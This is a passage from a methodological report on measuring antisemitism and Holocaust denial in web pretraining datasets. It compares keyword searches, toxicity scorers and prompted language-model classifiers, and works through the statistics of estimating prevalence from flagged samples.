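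To judge the candidates, the researchers used BERT, an older language model, which they had further trained on 56,000 similar posts. BERT turns a word in context into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. The researchers calculated each candidate's average similarity to 14 of the known expressions. They repeated this with ten different amounts of surrounding text and labelled a candidate antisemitic if it scored above the median at least nine times.

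The researchers checked the labels against glossaries and, for expressions that weren't in any glossary, against the first page of Google results. By this standard, 29 of the 94 candidates were antisemitic. The program had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83, which means it flagged 38 expressions, 24 of them correctly, and missed five.

The program's mistakes included "new york city" and "plain sight". The answer key also has at least one odd entry. It counts "nostra aetate" as a known antisemitic term, apparently because the phrase appears in a glossary on the history of antisemitism. *Nostra aetate* is the Vatican's 1965 declaration that rejected blaming the Jewish people for the death of Jesus. The researchers chose the nine-out-of-ten rule because it worked best on these candidates, so the program may do worse on new ones.

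Even correctly identified coded terms are of limited use for searching a web crawl. They include "central bank", "federal reserve" and "interest groups", which can be codes on an extremist forum but are ordinary economic and political terms almost everywhere else. A search of FineWeb for "federal reserve" would return a huge number of financial news stories. Coded terms work better in combination, for example when two or three appear close together, or for choosing pages for a person to read.

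Many atrocity deniers call themselves "revisionists", but historians also use that word for anyone who challenges an accepted interpretation of events such as the Cold War.

Searching by meaning rather than wording could find some pages that contain no telltale words. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a two-stage search of a model's pretraining data to check whether it contained the answers to factual questions. The researchers first searched by keyword and had a language model judge whether the results were relevant. If none were, they used a second index, with an embedding for each passage, to find passages close in meaning to the question.

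An auditor could use a paragraph from a denialist essay as the query in the same way. Someone would still have to read the results, because they would probably include rebuttals, which cover the same subject in much the same terms. Computing embeddings for a whole dataset also takes far more computation than indexing its words.

### From hits to an estimate

Suppose an auditor searches a dataset for a phrase that deniers often use, and Elasticsearch reports 10,000 hits. By default, Elasticsearch stops counting exactly at 10,000, so the auditor first needs to check whether this is the real total. If the response marks the count as "eq", it is exact. If it marks the count as "gte" (greater than or equal to), the real total could be higher, and the auditor can get it by setting track_total_hits to "true".

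The auditor then reads 200 of the hits, chosen at random rather than from the top of the ranking. Thirty endorse denial, and the other 170 rebut it, report on it or use the phrase in some other sense. Applying that 15% share to all the hits gives an estimate of 1,500 endorsing documents.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different share. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 0.025. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 10% to 20%, or about 1,000 to 2,000 documents. Reading 800 hits instead of 200 would halve the width of the interval if the share stayed the same.

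*What's In My Big Data?* uses the same approach for personal data. The researchers searched for patterns that look like phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand, and scaled their totals by the share that were real. In C4, 92% of the apparent phone numbers were real, but only 56% of the apparent IP addresses were. In a dataset of image captions, only 7% of the apparent phone numbers were real. Because precision can vary this much between datasets, an auditor can't measure it in C4 and apply the result to FineWeb.

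The interval of 1,000 to 2,000 reflects only sampling error, not disagreement over the labels. If a second reader judged that only 22 of the 200 documents endorsed denial, the estimate would drop to 1,100. In FineWeb, some of the estimated 1,500 documents could also be the same page from different snapshots.

The biggest omission is denial that doesn't use the phrase. To estimate how much there is, the auditor could collect 50 denialist pages another way, perhaps from known sites, and count how many contain the phrase. If only 10 do, the search has a recall of about 20%, and the dataset might hold 7,500 endorsing documents instead of 1,500. That estimate would still be unreliable, because pages on dedicated denial sites probably use the standard phrases more often than comments on forums about other subjects do.

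Searching for more phrases raises recall but also returns more irrelevant documents. The auditor should join the phrases with OR in a single search, because adding up separate totals counts some documents twice. With a long list of single words, the result also depends heavily on how many of them a document must contain to count as a match.

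## Classifying sampled documents

A keyword search misses denial that uses none of the phrases on the auditor's list. An auditor can avoid relying on a list by drawing documents at random from the whole dataset and judging each one. Because hateful text is rare, the sample must contain far more documents than people can read, so a classifier labels them all and people check some of the labels.

Drawing the sample is easier than classifying it, even from billions of documents, because reservoir sampling reads the dataset only once. To draw 200,000 documents, a program keeps the first 200,000 it reads. After that, it keeps the *n*th document with probability 200,000/*n*, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. Every document therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample.

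Reviewers can estimate the classifier's precision by reading a random sample of the documents it flagged. Recall is harder to measure because they must also read documents the classifier passed as harmless, where missed cases are rare. If one in 5,000 of these documents is a missed case, a reviewer who reads a random 1,000 has an 82% chance of finding none.

### Types of classifier

A toxicity scorer estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful. The best known is Perspective API, a free service by Google and its Jigsaw unit, which also gives separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. The auditor chooses a threshold and counts every text that scores above it. Scorers are quick, but an auditor can't give them a definition of antisemitism. Perspective will also stop after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and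 Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to rerun an audit that used it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for research that depends on such tools.

A fine-tuned classifier is an existing language model that researchers have trained further on labelled examples. It can specialise in antisemitism, but it learns only what its examples contain. Halevy (2023), in *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to supply missing background knowledge by collecting 618 entries from Wikipedia on antisemitic events, people, publications and slurs. A program searched each tweet for these names and added the matching descriptions to the start of the tweet before classification. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 6% to 20%. The dataset had only 380 hateful tweets, too few to be sure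 that the method works.

A prompted language model receives written instructions along with the document, so the auditor can put a definition in the prompt and change it without collecting new examples. This method is slow and expensive, and the labels can change with the model or the wording of the prompt. Auditors sometimes combine the two approaches by having a large model label a sample and then fine-tuning a smaller, cheaper model on those labels.

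### What toxicity scores miss

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) found that tone is a poor guide to antisemitism. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, they ran Perspective on 3,642 German posts from the Covid pandemic, about 3,200 from Telegram and 400 from Twitter. Their team had labelled 679 of the posts as expressing or discussing antisemitism.

These posts had a median score of 0.70 for identity attacks, against 0.33 for the other posts. The median was 0.83 for openly antisemitic posts but only 0.53 for posts that used codes, such as blaming a "financial elite" for the pandemic. At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, Perspective would have missed about a third of the openly antisemitic posts and more than half of the posts that used codes or likened pandemic rules to the Nazi persecution of Jews.

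Swapping a single word could bring a post's toxicity score below the 0.5 threshold. When Mihaljević and Steffen replaced the words for Jews with the German word for "globalist" in 89 openly antisemitic posts, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 to 49.

Perspective does worse on Holocaust denial, though the evidence is only one pair of sentences. A sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity and 0.93 for identity attack, while a statement that the Holocaust never happened scored 0.13 and 0.07. Perspective seems to respond to grim words, and the denial contained almost none.

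Across the whole dataset, posts that criticised antisemitism also scored higher than posts that endorsed it on every measure except threats. Part of this gap may come from the platform, since tweets scored higher in general. Judging by the paper's percentages, nearly all the critical posts were tweets, while most of the endorsing ones came from Telegram. Still, an auditor who used Perspective to look for denial would probably collect many museum pages and few politely worded denial essays.

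### Giving a language model the definition

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn gave eight open models the IHRA definition and had them label 11,315 tweets from a later version of the dataset that Jikeli's annotators built. People had marked 1,953 of these tweets (17%) as antisemitic.

The most successful prompt took the model through five steps:

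1. Break the post into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Judge the author's stance towards Jews.

The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each tweet 30 times and took the majority label. Its F1 score was 0.66. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed about a third of the antisemitic tweets, and about a third of the tweets it flagged would not have been antisemitic.

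Patel and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. Removing the step on whether a post promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it hurt performance, as did removing the step on sarcasm or the one on stance. Most models seemed to do slightly better without the instruction to compare the post with the definition. For these tweets, working out how the author meant the words apparently helped more than being reminded of the definition again.

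The researchers then read 260 tweets that all eight models had mislabelled. Offensive language or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the errors, and quotations and news reports for 25%. The models tended to flag harmless tweets because of offensive words, and to miss antisemitic ones phrased as quotations or news. They also mistook misspellings of "likes" and the name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández for a slur. Some of the other errors may have occurred because the annotators could look at images, links and replies that the models weren't given.

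Some models also failed to give usable labels, including one version of Google's Gemma 3, which failed on 15% of the posts. Patel and colleagues excluded such posts when comparing the models. In an audit, excluding them could bias the count, since the documents a model refuses to label may well include some of the most hateful.

Newer models have done better. Wiedemann and Wehrend tested 15 models on their 803 hand-labelled German posts, and Gemma 4 31B came first with an F1 of 0.83 (precision 0.86, recall 0.80). Information about who had written a post helped many of the older models to recognise news reports and criticism. It made almost no difference to the newest ones, presumably because they could classify these posts from the text alone.

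The 0.83 can't be compared directly with the 0.66 because the posts, languages and categories differ. It may also be slightly too high. To get enough examples of rare categories, Wiedemann and Wehrend chose many of the test posts from those that other language models had flagged. Posts that every model misses are therefore probably scarcer in the test than on the platforms, which would inflate recall.

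They also scored denial and distortion separately, which none of the other tests described here did. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b, the faster model they had chosen to label their full set of posts. It found nine of the 13 posts that denied the Holocaust and wrongly flagged six others. It found only six of the 19 posts that distorted the Holocaust. With so few posts, two or three different answers would change the scores considerably, but the result for distortion is still poor.

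### From posts to web pages

Most of this evidence comes from social media, where a text is often a single remark. A web page can have thousands of words, and the hateful part may be one paragraph.

Halevy and colleagues came closest to testing longer texts. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of antisemitic incidents at universities, usually one or two sentences long. The model recognised 94% as antisemitic, and it wrongly flagged none of the thousands of machine-written reports about harmless events, such as a Passover seder or a Jewish folk dance class.

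In a test on 224 student newspaper articles, GPT-4o flagged 37 as describing an antisemitic incident. Expert annotators had identified 19 such articles, and GPT-4o caught 10 of them, giving it a precision of 27% and a recall of 52.6%.

Length can't explain the whole drop, because the harmless texts were also much harder to classify. The researchers had selected articles with keywords about Jews, Israel, Palestine and Gaza, so the harmless ones covered topics like campus politics rather than folk dancing. The test also included only 19 incidents. Its task differs from an audit's because an article that reports swastika graffiti counts as a correct find, even though it only discusses antisemitism. A good score therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell a denial essay from a newspaper report about one.

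The table compares the tests of prompted models.

| Test | Texts | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 11,315 tweets | Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.66 |
| Wiedemann and Wehrend, all antisemitism | 803 German posts | Gemma 4 31B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Wiedemann and Wehrend, denial only | 13 cases in the same posts | gpt-oss 120b | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
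| Wiedemann and Wehrend, distortion only | 19 cases in the same posts | gpt-oss 120b | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Halevy and colleagues | 224 newspaper articles | GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

*KnowBias* (2019), an older study of political bias, met the same difficulty with long texts. Its classifier, trained on political tweets, labeled about 83% of the test tweets correctly, but its labels for long articles were inaccurate and inconsistent. The paper suggests that neutral sentences may have diluted the opinions, and proposes removing those sentences before classifying the rest. This could backfire in an audit for denial, because a museum page without its neutral sentences may consist mostly of the myths it rebuts.

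Small classifiers can also process only short inputs. HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language, takes at most 512 tokens at a time. If a forum thread has 4,000 tokens, HateBERT would not process a denialist comment near the end unless the auditor split the thread into chunks.

An auditor who splits a page into chunks has to combine their scores, and a common choice is to give the page the score of its worst chunk. This makes long harmless pages more likely to be flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless page with 40 chunks has a 33% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Long histories of the Holocaust would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they have many chunks and a lot of grim vocabulary.

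Large language models can read most web pages whole, so neither problem rules them out. But good scores on tweets don't guarantee good scores on web pages, so the models need to be tested on web pages, including long threads and detailed rebuttals.

### Three million web pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested their classifier on web pages, labelling a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Their five categories of harm are hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

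Within each category, a page is Safe, Topical or Toxic. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harm. Topical pages discuss it without promoting it, like a history of riots or an academic study of conspiracy theories. Toxic pages promote it, for example by spreading racial hatred or health disinformation. The scheme is more useful for an audit than a single toxicity score because the Topical and Toxic labels roughly separate text that discusses a harm from text that endorses it.

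To build a test set, Mendu and colleagues started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used GPT-4o to pick out every page remotely connected with one of the harms, which left about 50,000. From these they chose pages on a range of topics and added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two specialists labelled each page, with fairly good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

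The team then wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, with examples and instructions to reason step by step. These are its results for Toxic pages:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 |

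The prompt missed about two in five of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false positives. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. An audit for denial most needs to classify this kind of page correctly. The overall figure of 0.87 obscures the weakness because it includes pornography, which is easier to recognise.

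Perspective did worse on the same pages, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 for any harm. But the prompt did not transfer well to other models. Its recall was 0.03 with a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash. An auditor who reuses a published prompt with a different model therefore has to test it again.

After the test, the team ran the prompt with GPT-4o on all three million pages. The figures are percentages of pages.

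| Category | Common Crawl, Toxic | Common Crawl, Topical | C4, Toxic | C4, Topical | FineWeb, Toxic | FineWeb, Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
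| Any harm | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

In several columns the categories add up to more than the total, presumably because a page can belong to more than one.

Pages that promote hate or violence, or an ideological harm, make up a larger share of C4 and FineWeb than of the raw Common Crawl. One likely reason is that Common Crawl has more shopping sites. Mendu and colleagues note that the quality filters for C4 and FineWeb remove these sites. They also credit keyword filters with lowering the overall toxicity of both datasets, but that can be true only of C4, since FineWeb's builders don't use C4's word list.

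None of these percentages measures antisemitism or denial specifically. The hate and violence category would include abusive pages about Jews, along with racist abuse and calls for terrorism. A denial essay could fall into that category, into ideological harm as misinformation or a conspiracy theory, alongside false claims about vaccines, or into both. Adding the two categories together wouldn't give an upper limit for denial, because the prompt missed around 40% of the Toxic pages in each.

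The Toxic figures for hate are also sensitive to small errors. The test set had 59 Topical and 43 Toxic pages on hate and violence, but in FineWeb the prompt labelled about twelve times as many pages Topical as Toxic. If 3.5% of FineWeb's pages only discuss hate or violence and the prompt mislabels one in 20 of them as Toxic, those errors alone would make up 0.175% of all pages, more than half of the reported 0.3%.

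To make labelling cheaper, the team also fine-tuned a small model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of the pages GPT-4o had labelled. Its input is limited to 1,024 tokens. Its F1 for any harm is 0.85, but for Toxic pages on hate and violence its precision is 0.59 and its recall 0.44. As with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, these scores measure agreement with the larger model's labels, not human judgement.

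Mendu and colleagues have published the prompt, the 491 test pages and a sample of C4 labelled by HarmFormer. An auditor looking for atrocity denial could reclassify the pages labelled Toxic for hate or ideological harm, using a narrower question. This would find some examples quickly, but it wouldn't measure prevalence, because HarmFormer would already have missed many of the relevant pages.

### Extremist documents in Dolma

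In *Beyond the pale*, an audit of Dolma published in August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) added a second classifier and an expert reader. They used reservoir sampling to draw 200,000 documents, then prompted four language models to classify each one as extremist or not. The prompt required a "yes" or "no" based on the text alone, ignoring its source and author.

They tried three definitions of extremism:

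- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy or make it easier for others to do so.
- J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, defines it as the belief that a group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide.
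- Alex Schmid, a terrorism researcher, describes political expression outside the mainstream and lists typical traits, such as intolerance, opposition to democracy and a preference for violence over persuasion.

None of the three definitions mentions atrocity denial. A model might classify a polite denial essay as promoting hatred and so answer "yes" under the British definition. To answer "yes" under Berger's definition, it would have to infer a call for hostile action that the essay may not contain.

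Each model also classified the documents using a combined prompt, which contained all three definitions and covered documents that met any of them. This tested consistency, because a model that does the task correctly should flag at least as many documents with the combined prompt as with any single definition. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rechecked every flagged document with the combined prompt. The table gives the number of documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many GPT-4o mini confirmed.

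| Model | British government | Berger | Schmid | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

Llama failed the consistency check because it flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 when meeting any of the three definitions was enough. GPT-4o mini rejected most of the documents it had flagged. Nikolaev and Mattheis thought Qwen 3.5 had the best balance of consistency and precision, while Gemma 4 was the most cautious and had the smallest share of its results rejected.

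Before the recheck, the counts range from 195 to 1,356, a sevenfold difference on the same 200,000 documents. Afterwards they range from 150 to 286. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4o mini made the final classification of every document counted, and much of the agreement could reflect how that model classifies extremism. The recheck can also only remove documents, so it cannot recover extremist text that the first model missed.

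In the smallest but most informative step, Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

| Mattheis's judgement | British government | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News article | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
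| Problematic but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without knowledge of local politics | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only ten of the documents, a third of the sample, were extremist, although two language models had flagged all of them. Nine of the ten were right-wing, and two of those nine called for violence. Another six documents were hate speech. News articles caused errors, as they had with tweets and Microsoft's web pages. Some documents were conversations between several people but had no breaks between comments, so they looked like the work of a single author. This makes it hard for a reader or a model to tell a hateful comment from a reply that objects to it.

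The results mention antisemitism only as one of several kinds of hatred that could qualify a document as hate speech, along with hatred of Muslims, racism and homophobia. Nikolaev and Mattheis don't report how many of the six documents were antisemitic, and they have no category for Holocaust denial. Mattheis would probably have coded an essay denying the Holocaust as right-wing extremism, since repeating an extremist conspiracy theory was enough for that label, but the published counts don't show whether the sample contained such an essay.

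Nikolaev and Mattheis also checked which websites the extremist and hateful documents came from, to see whether a blocklist could have caught them. The most openly extremist sites each supplied only one document in the whole sample. Other hateful text came from comments on message boards and information sites. The sources also included an Israeli news site and a satirical encyclopedia, which few people would put on a blocklist.

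One source was Unicorn Riot's archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. The archive exposes these groups, but the models were instructed to ignore the source, so they could classify the chats only by their content.

A separate lookup for Kiwi Farms, the harassment forum, found five documents, or 0.0025% of the sample. This is about 60 times the forum's 0.00004% share of the tokens in C4. Five documents are too few for a precise comparison, and documents and tokens are different units, but the forum may well be more common in Dolma than in C4, whose word list would have removed many of the forum's pages.

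From the 30 readings, Nikolaev and Mattheis concluded that roughly half of the documents that passed both models contained extremism or hate speech. That is about 100 documents in the sample, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has around 5 billion documents excluding computer code, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million such documents. They argue that even if this estimate is ten times too high, Dolma contains hundreds of thousands.

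They call the estimate a lower bound because the first model must have missed some extremist documents. This correctly accounts for the misses but ignores sampling error. The "half" comes from 16 of 30 documents, and another sample of 30 could have given a noticeably lower share.

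## Turning counts into a prevalence estimate

Nikolaev and Mattheis put extremist and hateful text at about 0.05% of Dolma documents. The best-known figures for hate speech in Common Crawl are roughly a hundred times higher. They come from *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), which ran three detectors over the same sample of web pages. The detectors are now out of date, but the study is still one of the clearest examples of how much a count depends on the detector used.

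### Three detectors on one sample

Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files in the snapshot for November and December 2020 and filtered the text by language, which left 5,835,339 pages. They used three detectors. HateSonar is a statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, and DELIMIT is a version of BERT trained on social media posts. The third detector only counts words and phrases from Hatebase, a list of slurs that also contains ordinary words such as "slave".

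| Detector | Pages flagged |
|---|---|
| HateSonar | 4.02% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% |
| Hatebase list, at least 1 match | 17.78% |
| Hatebase list, at least 3 matches | 6.38% |
| Hatebase list, at least 10 matches | 1.16% |

Luccioni and Viviano required three matches for their headline figure because word lists produce so many false positives. That is sensible, but nothing in the data makes three a better choice than two or five, and the estimate falls fifteenfold as the threshold rises from one match to ten. Long pages are also more likely than short ones to reach any threshold.

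The three detectors flagged similar shares of pages (4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38%), but agreement between them on which pages to flag was low. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race, while many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages that mention violence against particular ethnic groups. Each detector found clear hate speech that the others missed. Based on the totals alone, the share of pages flagged by at least one detector could be anywhere from 6.4% (if the smaller sets lay entirely inside the largest) to 15.6% (if no page appeared in more than one set).

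The third version of the *What's in the Box?* preprint, dated 31 May 2021, gives the sample size as 115 GB of text, while Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite about 81 GB. They may have used another version, since the preprint had two earlier versions that month and the paper appeared at a conference in August. The difference hardly matters, because at the same page length, 81 GB would be about 4 million pages, and chance would move a figure of 5% by only about 0.02 percentage points. The gap between HateSonar and the word list is more than a hundred times as large, so it comes from the detectors, and a bigger sample would not have closed it.

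Luccioni and Viviano also tested a popular quality filter. They sorted the pages into three equal groups by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A model trained on Wikipedia gives low scores to pages that read like Wikipedia. In the lowest-perplexity group, 0.08% of pages had ten or more sexual terms, compared with 0.73% of the whole sample. For ten or more hate terms, the shares were 1.17% and 1.16%. HateSonar flagged slightly fewer pages in the lowest-perplexity group than in the whole sample (3.47%), and DELIMIT flagged slightly more (5.77%). The filter presumably catches pornographic pages because they are often strings of keywords. A hateful article in complete sentences passes, and a polite denial essay should pass even more easily.

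In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven leading models and found that these newer tools still rated the same content inconsistently.

### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. A correction by Rogan and Gladen dates from 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to use it. In the notation of an audit, it is

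*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

where

- *p* is the true prevalence
- *q* is the share of documents that the classifier flags
- *Se* is its sensitivity, another name for recall
- *Sp* is its specificity, the share of documents outside the category that it correctly leaves unflagged.

The formula comes from splitting the flagged documents into true cases and false alarms: *q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the correction, which fails if the classifier flags true cases and other documents at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero.

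Suppose that 0.05% of a dataset denies an atrocity, and that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Most people would call that a good classifier. In a million documents, it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Everything else | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,395 | 989,605 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.04% of the documents, about 21 times the true share, and fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. Perfect recall would raise that precision only to just under 5% (500 correct flags among 10,495). Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would increase precision to 29%. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which measures rule-breaking content at the image-sharing company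 Pinterest, tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

With a flagged share of 1.0395%, the formula gives the true prevalence of 0.05% only if the auditor knows the exact specificity. An auditor who assumed 99.1% would get 0.18%, more than three times the true figure, and one who assumed 98.9% would get −0.08%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that a negative result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The 0.18% estimate is more dangerous because it looks reasonable.

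Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of reading. To know a false alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 documents that aren't denial, and even that margin of error is too large in this example. Specificity is also too uncertain in Edwards and colleagues' worked example. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the validation data.

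Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure. They apply the correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when labelling errors are large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. In the example above, the false alarm rate is 96% of the measured prevalence. At that level, having people read the flagged documents makes more sense than relying on a formula.

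Correcting the count cannot make up for a detector that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions, includes a batch in which the detector raised no flags, so the formula had no flags to correct. An audit that reports no denial therefore has to show that its detector can recognise denial.

### Test scores on selected pages

A precision figure from a test set seems to offer a shortcut. If a classifier's precision is 73%, an auditor could multiply the number of flagged documents by 0.73. This doesn't work, because precision depends on how common the category is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

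precision = *Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

On a test set of 250 denial pages and 250 others, the same classifier, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99%, finds 200 of the denial pages and flags two or three of the others, so its precision is about 99%. In the random million, its precision was under 4% because denial pages were much rarer there. Ignoring this difference in prevalence is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures its effect in a working dataset whose examples a detector had selected.

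Test designers add extra harmful pages because a random set of 500 might contain none. Recall and specificity depend on which pages are in the test, and designers often choose difficult ones, so the measured values may not hold for the full dataset. They still seem safer to apply there than precision, which also depends directly on prevalence.

Correcting a count with error rates from a different kind of sample can give an impossible prevalence, as the test by Mendu and colleagues shows. Of their 491 pages, 43 promote hate or violence. With a recall of 61% and a precision of 73%, their GPT-4o prompt must have flagged about 26 of these, and about 10 other pages wrongly. Ten errors among 448 pages is a false alarm rate of 2.2%. Yet the same prompt flagged only 0.3% of a million FineWeb pages in this category, so its false alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.3%. Unlike most of the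 web, the test set was full of pages that discuss hatred and other harms. Putting 0.3% and the test's error rates into the correction formula gives a prevalence of about −3%.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured the drop directly. They drew 240,000 random tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label every one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They then scored publicly available detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over every possible threshold:

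| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck, a suite of purpose-built test cases | 87.2% |
| Existing academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% |

Part of the fall is due to how rare hateful tweets are in a random sample, where a detector that ranked tweets blindly would score only about 0.7%. The rest has to do with the other content in real tweets. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up almost a third of the best detectors' highest-ranked tweets. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted someone else's hateful remark. The language models that Tonneau and colleagues prompted were small, so a current one would probably do better, but it would still have to classify the same mix of content.

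A classifier that scores well on hate speech in general may also do poorly on antisemitism. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models that all had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 95% on HateCheck, and found that their errors were still uneven across target groups. Audits therefore need separate error rates for antisemitism and for denial.

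Dobi and colleagues draw validation items from the same sample they are measuring, so the error rates apply to the population being studied. For a rare category, however, even a large validation set contains few true cases.

### How many documents in Dolma?

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated prevalence in Dolma by reading documents rather than using a formula. Applying their rate of 1 in 2,000 to 5 billion documents gives 2.5 million, but that rate depends on Mattheis having confirmed 16 of 30 documents.

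Sixteen of the 30 documents is 53%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 70%. Applying that interval to the roughly 200 sampled documents that both language models flagged gives 72 to 140 documents in the sample and 1.8 to 3.5 million in Dolma. Counting only the 10 documents that Mattheis classed as extremist gives about 1.7 million, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.6 million. These intervals are slightly too precise, because the 30 documents were drawn ten from each of three overlapping lists, which gave a document on all three more chances of selection, and because a single expert read them all.

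Nikolaev and Mattheis acknowledge that chance may have considerably affected their estimate. The interval comfortably supports their more cautious figure of "hundreds of thousands", provided another expert would agree with most of Mattheis's labels.

The number of missed documents is much more uncertain. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends estimating it from a random sample of unflagged items, but Nikolaev and Mattheis "concede defeat" here. Their decision is reasonable, because even if they had read 3,000 rejected documents and found no misses, their full sample could still have contained 200, twice as many as they estimate they caught.

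The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about denial from the sample. Suppose experts had searched all 200,000 documents and found no denial. If a share *p* of Dolma is denial, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 200,000. A rate of up to 0.0015%, or 75,000 documents in 5 billion, would therefore remain plausible. If the experts recognised only half of the denial they read, the limit would double to 150,000.

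Finding only a few denial documents would not give a precise estimate either. Two in the sample would suggest 50,000 in Dolma, with an interval from about 6,000 to 180,000.

### Why the published figures differ

The main published estimates cover different things, and none of them measures antisemitism or denial.

| Source | Dataset | Category | Unit | Detector | Human check | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
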